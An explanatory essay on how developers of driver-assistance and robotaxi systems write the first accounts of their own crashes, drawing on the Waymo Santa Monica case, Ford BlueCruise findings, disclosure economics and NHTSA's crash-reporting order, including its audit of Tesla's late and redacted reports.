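# Conflicts of interest when developers write the first account of their system's failures

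## Who writes what after an automated-driving crash

After a crash involving an automated vehicle, the company that built the automated system (the developer) can publish a statement within hours. In the robotaxi business, the developer usually runs the cars as well. Its earliest description of the failure, whether in a public statement, a briefing or a report to a regulator, is the first account. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, usually takes one to two years to publish a final report on the cause, and for most road crashes it never writes one. In the meantime, the public, the press and often the authorities depend heavily on what the developer has told them.

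### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers and regulators classify these systems from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 is the important one for determining who is responsible for a crash.

A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human must supervise it constantly. Some versions, such as Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, but they must still keep watch. Systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems and do all the driving within set conditions. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system signals them to. At Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, nobody in the car has to do anything. Level 5 systems, which would drive anywhere, do not yet exist as products.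 The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, includes these definitions in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of an order that requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's simpler descriptions for consumers are "You Drive, You Monitor" for Level 2 and "System Drives, You Ride" for Level 4.

After a Level 2 crash, a company can truthfully say that the driver, whose job was to watch the road, failed to do it. In early 2024, Ford drivers using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in San Antonio and then in Philadelphia, and three people died in total. Neither driver braked or steered. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the San Antonio driver was looking at the car's infotainment screen, and that the Philadelphia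 driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. It also faulted Ford's driver-monitoring system. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look away repeatedly without a warning, and the system could not tell a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held up in the same line of sight.

People are "poor monitors of automation", according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which cites decades of research in several industries. An account that holds the supervising driver responsible can therefore be true and still leave out something the manufacturer could have changed.

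A company running a Level 4 car with an empty driver's seat cannot blame a driver in the car for a crash. It can blame another road user, the road, or a person giving remote assistance, meaning advice sent to a driverless vehicle from elsewhere, but otherwise only its own system. Many test vehicles, however, carry a safety driver who is supposed to step in. NHTSA still counts the prototype as an automated driving system, but the company can blame the safety driver, and the NTSB has found that safety drivers become inattentive too.

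### What NHTSA and the NTSB can do

NHTSA sets safety standards but does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and the agency checks afterwards. In September 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, a vehicle without the usual human controls, after Tesla had put it into commercial service in Austin. Once a vehicle is on the road, the agency can demand information, open a defect investigation, require a recall and seek civil penalties. According to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, it tries to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and the deeper engineering analysis within eighteen.

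NHTSA investigates whether a vehicle or a piece of software has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, while the NTSB determines why a particular crash happened. The federal statute, in govinfo's *Title 49*, lets other agencies take part in an NTSB investigation but not in deciding probable cause, the Board's formal finding of what caused an accident.

The NTSB can say what went wrong, but it cannot fine anyone, order a recall or write a rule. It makes recommendations, which recipients may ignore. By its own count in *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, recipients across all forms of transport carried out 82 percent of the recommendations it has closed. The record on automated vehicles looks less encouraging. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, lists six recommendations,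 going back to 2015, on which the Board rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. He adds that the Board rated a few other responses acceptable.

The NTSB also chooses which road crashes to investigate. It reports in *The Investigative Process* that it investigates about 60 accidents a year outside aviation, across highways, rail, shipping and pipelines. An estimated 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The great majority of crashes involving automation will therefore never get an independent finding of cause from the NTSB, and the developer's account may remain the most detailed one available.

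### The documents, in order

A crash in Santa Monica, California, led to most of the usual documents within six weeks. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a robotaxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, struck a nine-year-old girl crossing the street near an elementary school. She had minor injuries. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty.

The press statement is normally the first thing the public sees, and no regulator checks it before it goes out. Waymo published its blog post on the evening of January 28, five days after the crash, and Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that this was how the wider public first learned of it. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) quotes the post as saying that the pedestrian "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a tall SUV". Waymo also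 said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its own model showed an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). Waymo called the difference a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

Officials may hear earlier through a briefing, which can be a call, a meeting or a showing of video. A briefing may leave little for anyone else to examine. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened.

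The mandatory report comes next. Under the Standing General Order, in place since 2021, a company must report the more serious crashes to NHTSA within five days of learning of them. Waymo filed on January 28, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation the same day to determine whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The report is an official record, but the company writes it. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency publishes the entries as submitted, except for personal details and material that a company claims is confidential.

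If the NTSB takes the case, it publishes a preliminary report after roughly a month. Its report on the Santa Monica crash, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), came out on March 3 with a warning that its contents were "preliminary and subject to change". The NTSB had video from a school surveillance camera as well as from the car. It confirmed that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked. It also placed the crash in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one, which bears directly on NHTSA's question about caution. The report gives no speed at impact and makes no comparison with a human driver. Preliminary reports contain facts but no analysis, and in its *Media Resources* the NTSB asks journalists not to use them to speculate about the cause.

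When investigators have finished gathering facts, the NTSB opens the public docket, a file of interview transcripts, laboratory reports and other evidence. This is often the first real chance for outsiders to see the evidence behind the summaries. Until then, only the NTSB may release information about the investigation, and a participating company that releases any without permission risks being removed from the investigation.

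The final report comes last and contains the analysis, the probable cause (which may include contributing factors), and the recommendations. In major cases, the Board's five members vote to adopt it. The NTSB aims to finish it in 12 to 24 months, and since 2024 the law has required it to explain to Congress any report that takes longer than two years. The BlueCruise findings took about 25 months. In the San Antonio case, the NTSB's preliminary report established that the driver had been using BlueCruise, but the findings about repeated glances and the alert timer came only at the end of the investigation.

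### Conflict of interest, lying and early error

A writer has a conflict of interest when something they stand to gain or lose could bias the account, whether or not it does. A developer describing a crash involving its own system has such a conflict because it may face a recall, a penalty or a lawsuit, and the description may affect all of them. The conflict exists even if the developer is honest and the report is accurate.

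A driver who was supposed to be supervising the system also has an obvious stake in how a crash is explained. A regulator has a less obvious one, since the crash may expose a gap in its rules. Congress acted on this concern about regulators in 1974, when it moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other".

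Lying means asserting what one knows to be false and intending others to believe it. A writer with a conflict of interest may never do that, but can still bias an account by choosing which true facts to put first and which to leave out. Waymo had a stake in its comparison with a human driver, though its figures may be sound. They address how well the car braked once the girl appeared, but NHTSA had also asked whether the car should have been driving differently before then.

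Some early errors are honest. People who write within days of a crash do not yet know everything, and the Standing General Order requires companies to report on time even when they have not verified the information, so some of it will be wrong. NHTSA wrote in its opening summary that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had the video, described a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign, with the girl getting out of the last one and crossing behind the SUV ahead of it. Santa Monica police at first reported no injuries, and Waymo later told NHTSA of minor ones, a correction that went against the company's interest. Honest errors can help or hurt the writer, and writers correct them when better evidence comes in. A run of errors that all help the writer would call for another explanation, though it would not prove that the writer lied.

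### Three tests for an account

Motives are hard to establish from outside, so it is more useful to judge the account itself. The first test is whether others can check it. A reader of Waymo's post could not check the figure of under 6 mph without data from the car. The school's camera mattered because it gave investigators a record that Waymo did not own.

An account should also arrive early enough to prevent further harm. This matters more with software than with a single careless driver. When NHTSA opened its evaluation, the same generation of Waymo's system was driving an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and whatever it did outside one school it might do outside another. Even an excellent final report can come too late to prevent that if it takes two years, although the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations at any point before then.

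The last test is whether the account is complete. A report may omit material facts, or the record may omit reportable events, which is much harder to notice. After the BlueCruise investigations, the NTSB judged that NHTSA's data on crashes involving driver assistance were "likely not comprehensive". Part of the reason is a lack of data rather than concealment. The NTSB (2026) noted that no federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record data in a crash, and that manufacturers often lack the information they would need to report one.

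## Why a developer's first account tends to favour the developer

The people who draft a company's statement after a crash know that lawyers, regulators, investors and competitors will read it. Most of the resulting pressures favour saying less or directing attention away from the company.

### What an admission can cost

Civil liability is the most obvious pressure. An injured person may sue, and American courts let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. The company's lawyers therefore prefer to describe what happened without explaining why. They have a fair argument, since early explanations are often wrong, but the explanation would also help other people most.

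The risk of a recall gives a company another reason not to blame its own software for a crash. Blaming the software comes close to admitting a defect, and a recall can cover every car that runs the same software.

Robotaxi companies also need a state permit to sell rides, and the state can withdraw it, as California did in October 2023 with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Fear of losing the permit can also favour candour, because a regulator may forgive a crash more readily than a misleading report about it.

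A candid account can also lower the developer's share price. This costs shareholders money on the day the account comes out, and the executives who approve such accounts often hold shares. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a market of identical investors who receive public news about a security's future returns, and proved that more favourable news always produces a higher price. A privately held developer has to consider its next funding round.

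A full explanation of a failure may also teach rivals how the system detects objects, or where it is weak. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) offered a theory of why managers disclose selectively when some of what they know is proprietary, meaning that its release could change the firm's future earnings. A developer's worry about rivals is often genuine, but it is also a convenient excuse for leaving out embarrassing details, because outsiders cannot easily tell these from trade secrets.

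Developers can also favour their own system without meaning to. Engineers who have spent years developing a car to avoid collisions expect it to avoid them. When it hits something, they may look first for causes other than the car and sincerely believe what they find.

### A simple disclosure model

Suppose a company knows one damaging fact about a crash. Admitting it costs the company C in lawsuits, recalls and lost business. If the company keeps quiet, the fact emerges with probability p. The company then loses C, plus a penalty F for withholding the fact, plus R because regulators and customers trust it less. If the fact never emerges, the company loses nothing.

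The expected cost of silence is therefore p × (C + F + R). A company that only counts costs will disclose when this is more than C, that is, when

p > C / (C + F + R).

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Suppose C is 100, the penalty F is 1.5, and the loss of trust R is zero. The threshold is then 100/101.5, or 98.5%, so the company stays silent unless the fact is almost certain to come out. If R rises to 50, the threshold falls to 66%. If F also rises to 100, the threshold falls to 40%.

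The threshold depends only on the ratio of F + R to C. It is 50% when F + R equals C, and 10% when F + R is nine times C. A fine that looks large may therefore hardly affect the decision if the alternative is recalling a fleet.

The incentive to leave out a fact also depends on p, the probability that the fact will come out anyway. The school's camera in Santa Monica raised p. It is much lower for a fact recorded only in the company's own logs, unless an employee talks or a regulator demands the logs. The company acts on its own estimate of p, which may be too low.

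The model treats C as fixed, although an early admission may prompt a repair that prevents a second crash and a second set of lawsuits. It also leaves out delay. If a fact takes four years to emerge, the executives who withheld it may have left the company. Finally, it leaves out conscience and obedience to the law, although plenty of people report damaging facts for those reasons alone. The model therefore describes a company's incentive, and the company may well behave better than that incentive suggests.

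### When outsiders should read silence as bad news

The model also assumes that staying silent about a failure does a developer no harm as long as nobody finds out. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, silence harms those who keep it even if nobody discovers what they withheld.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie about it. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller always states the true number. The result requires only a ban on lying and a way to check the label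 afterwards, not a disclosure law.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes that the missing item is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best policy is to reveal everything. By the same argument, readers would assume the worst whenever a company reporting a crash gave the car's speed before braking but not its speed at impact.

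Both arguments depend on what the audience knows about the speaker. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can see the gap in the data. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explained why managers might withhold information even when releasing it would not help competitors. According to lecture notes from Duke University (2025), this can work because the market cannot treat silence as the worst news if the manager may have no information at all, so some managers who do have bad news stay silent and get the "benefit of doubt".

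Grossman's apple example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that there is an even chance the seller never counted them, and that buyers pay for the number they expect on average. A seller who has counted fewer than about 41 apples does better by keeping quiet, because unlabelled boxes also hold about 41 on average. Some of these boxes are uncounted and hold 50 on average, while the rest were counted and hold few apples. If buyers are 90% sure that the seller has counted, the cut-off falls to about 24 apples. At 99% it is still about nine, so even a small doubt about what the seller knows lets some bad news stay hidden.

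After a crash, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a silent developer is withholding information or lacks it. Driver-assistance systems are not required to record crash data, so a carmaker that says nothing about what its system did may not know. A robotaxi company has less excuse for silence because its cars carry cameras and other sensors, but outsiders still cannot tell whether it has finished analysing the recordings. Often they do not know that there is a question to ask. Few people reading about the BlueCruise crashes in 2024 would have thought to ask about the timer behind the distraction alert.

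People may also not be suspicious enough of what a developer leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player held private information and chose whether to show it to another. The informed players showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they predicted the other players' reactions accurately. Many of the other players were too trusting about what they had not seen, unless they got repeated feedback. The public rarely gets such feedback on crash reports.

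### How companies explain good and bad results

The best evidence on corporate explanations comes from letters to shareholders, the part of an annual report where management discusses the year. The law regulates these letters lightly, and auditors check only that they do not contradict the accounts. Hooghiemstra reviewed the research in *The Construction of Reality* (2003).

In 1983, Bettman and Weitz published an analysis of the causes given in 181 letters from 1972 and 1974. Managers tended to attribute good results to lasting causes inside the company that they could control, and bad results to temporary causes outside the company that they could not. Staw and colleagues, also in 1983, studied letters from 87 companies (Hooghiemstra's figure) for the 1977 fiscal year. Successful and unsuccessful companies both credited themselves for good results and blamed their industry or the wider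 environment for bad ones, though the pattern was somewhat stronger among the unsuccessful. The further a company's share price had fallen before the report came out, the more it blamed outside causes in its letter.

This asymmetry also appears in other countries, though its form varies. Tsang (2002), in *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated Bettman and Weitz's analysis on 208 reports from Singapore and found the same general pattern. Aerts, however, found that managers at 50 Belgian companies took credit for good results but attributed bad ones to internal and external causes about equally often. Hooghiemstra compared 278 American, Dutch and Japanese letters and found that explanations varied with culture.

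Researchers have argued for decades about whether managers shade these explanations deliberately or believe them. On the motivational view, people explain results in ways that protect their self-esteem or their image. On the informational view, people plan for success, so they attribute good results to the plan and bad ones to something that interfered with it. *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives* (Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and Luz, 2010) reports that Bettman and Weitz's results fitted the informational view for bad outcomes and the motivational view for good ones. Tsang's data favoured the informational view.

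If the informational view is even partly right, an honest engineering team will tend to produce a favourable account of a crash, and telling the team to be honest will not change that. But letters about profits are very different from crash reports, where a false statement can have legal consequences. The pattern also does not show that any particular explanation is wrong. Bowman, who studied 82 food-processing companies in the 1970s, found that the less successful ones complained about the weather and government price controls, but some of those complaints about the weather may well have been accurate.

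### What remains of a first explanation after a correction

A favourable first account can continue to influence people after it has been corrected. Many people who read a company's statement will never see the correction, and psychologists have found that even those who do may go on using the original explanation.

In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert tested how far discredited information about a cause continues to shape what people infer. The design they made famous in 1994 used a story about a warehouse fire. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, participants read 10 to 15 short statements, one after another. An early statement implies that carelessness caused the fire, and a later one corrects it. Researchers then ask open-ended questions to see which facts participants remember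 and which causes they rely on. Many people still reason from the discredited cause, even when they remember the correction.

In a later experiment, *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022), some participants read only a correction, while others also learned that the original statement had been an honest error or a lie. In the warehouse story, 65% of those who read only the correction acknowledged it but still referred to the discredited cause at least once. The figure was 81% among those who also had the error explained to them, and 50% among those who had the lie explained. For another story, about a van crash, the figures were only 22%, 25% and 18%. Most readers of that story recalled the correction and did not use the original cause again.

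The effect is therefore real but depends heavily on the story. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), participants who received a specific, detailed warning about the effect relied less on outdated information but did not stop relying on it. In *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), three experiments on retracted accusations against a fictional man produced mixed evidence. A developer probably gains something by speaking first, but it would be rash to quantify the gain because none of this work reproduces a two-year gap between a press statement and an NTSB report.

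### Whether declaring the conflict helps

Requiring writers to disclose their stake can make matters worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People did not discount a biased adviser's advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict of interest. Advisers who had disclosed a conflict could feel morally licensed to exaggerate, and they also had a strategic reason to, because they expected listeners to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

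One reply is that real advisers have reputations to lose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested this in an experiment where advisers advised clients on the values of jars of coins and had an incentive to talk up one jar. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still aggravate the problem, and that competition for clients might make such disclosure unnecessary. Other researchers have suggested that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harmful effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that disclosure looks best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. They were writing about medicine, but an engineer who sincerely believes in the car is in much the same position as a doctor who sincerely believes in a treatment.

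Declaring a conflict of interest helps even less with a Waymo crash report, because everyone already knows that Waymo has an interest in how people see it. Readers still would not know which facts were missing or how far to adjust the ones they had.

### Why a developer may be candid anyway

The case for letting the developer speak first is strong. Its engineers know what the sensors recorded and what the software was supposed to do with that data, and no investigator can learn this in a day. If the fault could recur, the developer can change the software or take cars off the road long before an outside body has finished its inquiry. It can also alert other companies and the authorities faster than anyone else. Requiring developers to stay quiet until investigators had reported would remove much of the bias, but it would also delay warnings.

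A developer also has to deal with the same people repeatedly. Grossman assumed a seller with no long-term relationship with the buyers because he wanted the strongest case for concealment. But a robotaxi company meets the same regulators after every serious crash, and if they catch it hiding something, it can expect them to doubt its later reports. This makes R large in the disclosure model. That risk may be why some companies volunteer unwelcome facts, as Waymo did about the girl's injuries in Santa Monica.

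Accepting blame may even benefit a company financially. The Business Journal reported on research by Lee, Peterson and Tiedens, who examined 21 years of shareholder letters from 14 companies. Companies that blamed poor performance on themselves, for example on managers' bad decisions, had higher share prices a year later. The researchers' explanation was that taking responsibility makes a company appear to be in control. The sample is small, and confident, well-run companies may find it easier to admit mistakes. Admitting a poor acquisition also does a company much less harm than admitting that its car failed to detect a child.

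### Four ways to lean without a false sentence

A developer that is truthful, or believes it is, can still give an account that favours itself, most simply by leaving things out. In Grossman's terms, a seller whose diamond weighs one ounce is being truthful if he says that it weighs at least half an ounce, or if he says nothing. A crash statement can likewise give the time when the car braked and leave out how long the obstacle had been in view. Vague wording can have the same effect as omission. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* cites a survey of company executives in which some finance chiefs admitted that they "do not mind 'fuzziness'" when disclosing bad news.

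Most crashes have several causes, and the writer decides which to emphasize. After the BlueCruise crashes, Ford could truthfully have pointed to the drivers without mentioning its monitoring system. The shareholder letters suggest that companies tend to choose causes outside the company.

A comparison can favour the developer even when every figure in it is correct. Waymo's Santa Monica comparison used an attentive human driver, which is a fairly demanding standard for reaction time, but a cautious driver might already have slowed down on seeing a line of cars outside a school. A company will also usually look better if it compares its crash rate with that of all human drivers, including drunk ones, than with that of sober drivers on the same streets.

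Timing is the hardest of the four to detect. A company can publish the favourable facts on the first day and hold the others until its review is complete. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) shows why a firm need not disclose immediately when investors do not know whether, or when, it learned something. It also shows that bad news about the market can lead a firm to disclose immediately, so an awkward fact may come out on a day when the whole industry already looks bad. An outsider would need a record of when the company's employees learned each fact to distinguish a slow review from a finding that the company held back.

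## Mandatory crash reports and their delays, thresholds and redactions

NHTSA's Standing General Order provides part of a record of when a company learned about a crash and requires each report to state how the company heard of it. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), NHTSA had few sources of timely crash notifications before the order, and these varied by manufacturer.

NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 and has revised it three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) took effect that August. The second revision, in May 2023, included some changes the industry had wanted, and the third, in June 2025, cut back several duties. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice dated May 26, responds to fourteen public comments and keeps the 2025 version unchanged for now. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Without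 a regulation or a renewal, the duty to report will end in April 2028.

### Which crashes count

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named in it. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, robotaxi developers and parts suppliers. Private owners do not have to report under it. The earlier rules could require several companies to report the same crash, but now one report is enough unless the companies have materially different information.

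A company's duty to report begins when it has "notice" of a crash, which NHTSA defines broadly. Notice can be a signal from the car, a newspaper article, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a remark from an employee. Unverified allegations count, so the company cannot wait for its engineers to confirm a complaint before reporting the crash.

The deadline, however, starts when the company receives notice of the crash, not when the crash happens. A carmaker that first learns of a crash from a lawsuit a year later can still report it on time. After its first report, it must pass on new information it receives, but NHTSA does not require it to seek more. A company can therefore comply with the order while knowing very little, and it has much control over what it knows because it designs the equipment that sends data from the car.

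For a crash to be reportable, the automation must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. An attempt to switch it on also counts, even if it failed. Without this window, a system that disengaged two seconds before impact would count as off, and the crash would look like the driver's alone. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, asked NHTSA to cut the window to five seconds, the figure in European rules. At 70 mph, a car covers about 500 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30. NHTSA kept the longer window because drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether the system is still on.

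The crash must also have happened on a public road and been serious enough. Since June 2025 the thresholds have been as follows.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
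| Property damage only, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |
| Property damage only, probably $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or crashed alone | No report | Report the following month |
| Property damage only, probably $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

The injured person may be in any vehicle or on foot, and the air bag deployment or tow may involve any of the vehicles. The order treats an automated car as involved even if it touches nothing, for example when its braking allegedly contributes to a collision between two other cars.

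The scheme is weakest on less serious driver-assistance crashes. Before June 2025, a manufacturer had to report a crash if a car with driver assistance on hit a guardrail and needed towing. Now it doesn't have to report such a crash unless an air bag deploys or somebody goes to hospital. NHTSA says it treats automated driving systems differently because they do all the driving. But a driver-assistance steering fault that damages a guardrail could later kill someone, and the agency would have to learn of the first crash from a complaint or a news story.

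NHTSA chose the rule on minor robotaxi damage to filter out crashes in which another vehicle ran into a stationary automated car. The agency accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is standing still. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, September 2026) describes two deaths in crashes that involved Teslas standing in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Those crashes were reportable because people died. If a robotaxi stopped in the same way and another car only dented its bumper, the order might not require a report.

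Commenters also asked for reports of near misses, but NHTSA refused because it would create extra work for companies. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone therefore does not appear in this database.

### What the company writes

The deadline for reporting a serious crash is five calendar days. The earlier versions required some reports within one day. Waymo filed its report on the Santa Monica crash on the last day allowed.

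The form covers such things as the vehicle, the road, the damage and the source of the company's information. If the company does not know something, it must explain why it left the answer out. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours of staff time, with an engineer spending one hour and an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information manager spending 20 minutes each. It expects around 3,700 reports a year on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving.

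The narrative is a free-text box in which the company describes what happened before, during and after the crash. The company can slant its account as it can in a press statement, but here it has a legal duty to be complete and truthful.

If the company later receives materially new information about a serious crash, such as a death or a changed finding about whether the automation was on, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA expects updates for about 9% of serious driver-assistance crashes and 4% of serious automated-driving crashes. Each update keeps the same report number but gets a new version number, so a reader could compare versions to see how the company's account changed, unless the company has redacted the narrative.

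Some commenters wanted independent verification of what companies report. NHTSA replied that it wanted reports while the evidence was fresh and that verification would delay them. The agency compares the reports with police records, press coverage and complaints, and can investigate further. Accepting unverified reports is sensible for a first alert, but it means the public database consists largely of companies' claims about their own products.

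### Tesla's late reports

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit (AQ25002) of Tesla's compliance with the order. The opening notice, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), covers an estimated 2.6 million vehicles and lists 123 reports. NHTSA had found numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis.

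NHTSA found the problem by reviewing the crash reports. Its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025), the list of consumer complaints behind the audit, is empty. A review of reports can catch only those that eventually arrive, so it would miss any crash that Tesla never reported.

Tesla told NHTSA that the delays came from a fault in its data collection, which it had since fixed. That could well be true, because a company that discovered a backlog of unprocessed data would naturally report many old crashes at once, and a company trying to hide crashes would have no obvious reason to report them at all. But the explanation is also Tesla's own first account of a failure in its reporting system. Only Tesla's internal records could confirm it, so NHTSA asked for them.

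NHTSA sent Tesla its questions in a letter dated October 10, 2025, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). For each of the listed reports, it asked when Tesla first had notice of the crash, why the report came when it did, and about the sources Tesla had entered on the form. Tesla had given the source as an "Internal Data Process Review" in some reports, and as a data privacy request, a verbal notification from an employee or the NTSB in others. For the crashes Tesla attributed to a data review, NHTSA asked what each relevant employee had done to find the crash and when the first of them heard about it.

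Other questions covered the reporting system as a whole. Tesla had to describe how it had identified reportable crashes since August 2021, who checked the reports for completeness, and every system outage that might have affected them. NHTSA also asked whether communication modules in the cars had malfunctioned, how Tesla had changed its automated searches for crashes, and whether any source of data was still incomplete.

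In the letter, NHTSA also asked what Tesla does when a customer's complaint or a lawsuit alleges something that Tesla's other data do not corroborate. Those data include telemetry (or telematics), which a car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer. Under the order, an allegation counts as notice, so Tesla must report it if it meets the thresholds, and can add in the narrative that its data show something different. If Tesla instead used telemetry to decide which allegations to report, it would be judging complaints against its own product.

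NHTSA then cited an article in The Independent and asked why Tesla had not reported the crash it described. According to the headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver for the crash, which killed four people, and denied a self-driving failure. Tesla may be right about the cause, but the duty to report does not depend on it. An allegation that driver assistance was on at the time could have been enough to trigger that duty.

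In an earlier version of the letter, dated September 25, NHTSA wrote that it had received information about crashes, alleged in consumer claims, that Tesla might not have reported. It asked for a list of every reportable crash since August 2021 that had come from such claims and was missing from Tesla's reports. In the October version, NHTSA replaced this request with the questions about uncorroborated complaints and the single crash, and moved Tesla's deadline from November 6 to November 21. Explaining its procedure takes Tesla much less work than listing the missing crashes, but the explanation is much less useful to anyone trying to count them.

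By early December 2026, more than a year after Tesla's answers were due, NHTSA did not appear to have published a finding or a penalty, so Tesla's explanation had been neither confirmed nor refuted.

### How a severe crash can hide itself

Data collection can also fail without a software fault or any intent to conceal. Suppose a company uses an automated search to find reportable crashes. When an air bag deploys, the car sends the company's servers its speed, its location and the state of the driver-assistance system. A program searches these messages for crashes in which the system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash, and alerts an employee, who files a report.

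If the crash destroys the car's antenna, modem or power supply before the message goes out, the servers receive nothing, the search finds nothing, and nobody gets an alert. Later, a relative of the driver may write to say that driver assistance was on, but an employee who checks the telemetry will find no record of the crash. If the company treats the missing record as a reason to doubt the relative, the damage that prevented the alert also leads the company to discount the relative's report, and the crash stays out of the database.

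A car is more likely to lose its connection in a high-speed collision or a fire than in a minor crash, so the worst crashes could be the most likely to go missing in this way. How often this happens is unknown. The company can also learn of fatal crashes from police or reporters, but police may not know or record whether driver assistance was on.

NHTSA's October letter only partly addresses this problem. Its question about faulty communication modules excludes communications that failed because of physical damage in a crash. Its question about uncorroborated complaints comes closer to addressing the problem. In a May 2026 notice, the agency reminded companies that notice of a crash "is not limited to information received only from telematics". The agency did not mention Tesla in that reminder, but any company that waits for its cars to confirm a crash should take it as a warning.

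Differences in telemetry also distort comparisons between companies. According to NHTSA, a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. A manufacturer with limited telemetry may have to wait for the owner to call, and the owner may not mention driver assistance. A low crash count may therefore reflect either a safe system or limited telemetry.

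### What Tesla redacts

A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields of a report as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions the system is built for), and the narrative. NHTSA has ruled out confidentiality for everything else on the form.

To claim confidentiality for the narrative, the company must tick a box, put brackets around the words it wants withheld, and send NHTSA's lawyers a letter supporting the claim. NHTSA tells companies to keep such claims narrow and does not promise to accept them. But once a company has filed a claim properly, the words stay hidden until the chief counsel rules on it, however long that takes. NHTSA can read the full text, but the public and state governments, some of which license robotaxis, cannot.

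Until May 2026, Tesla redacted the narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported. That month, 17 narratives became public. In two of the crashes, a person had been driving the car remotely, which goes well beyond the advice given in remote assistance. In many of the others, another road user had hit a stopped Tesla.

Both kinds of detail change how a crash count should be read. A reader who saw only the rows in NHTSA's table might have blamed the software for the crashes in which somebody ran into a stationary car, and for the two remote-control crashes, where the immediate question was what the remote driver did and could see. Tesla had therefore been withholding facts that helped it as well as facts that raised awkward questions.

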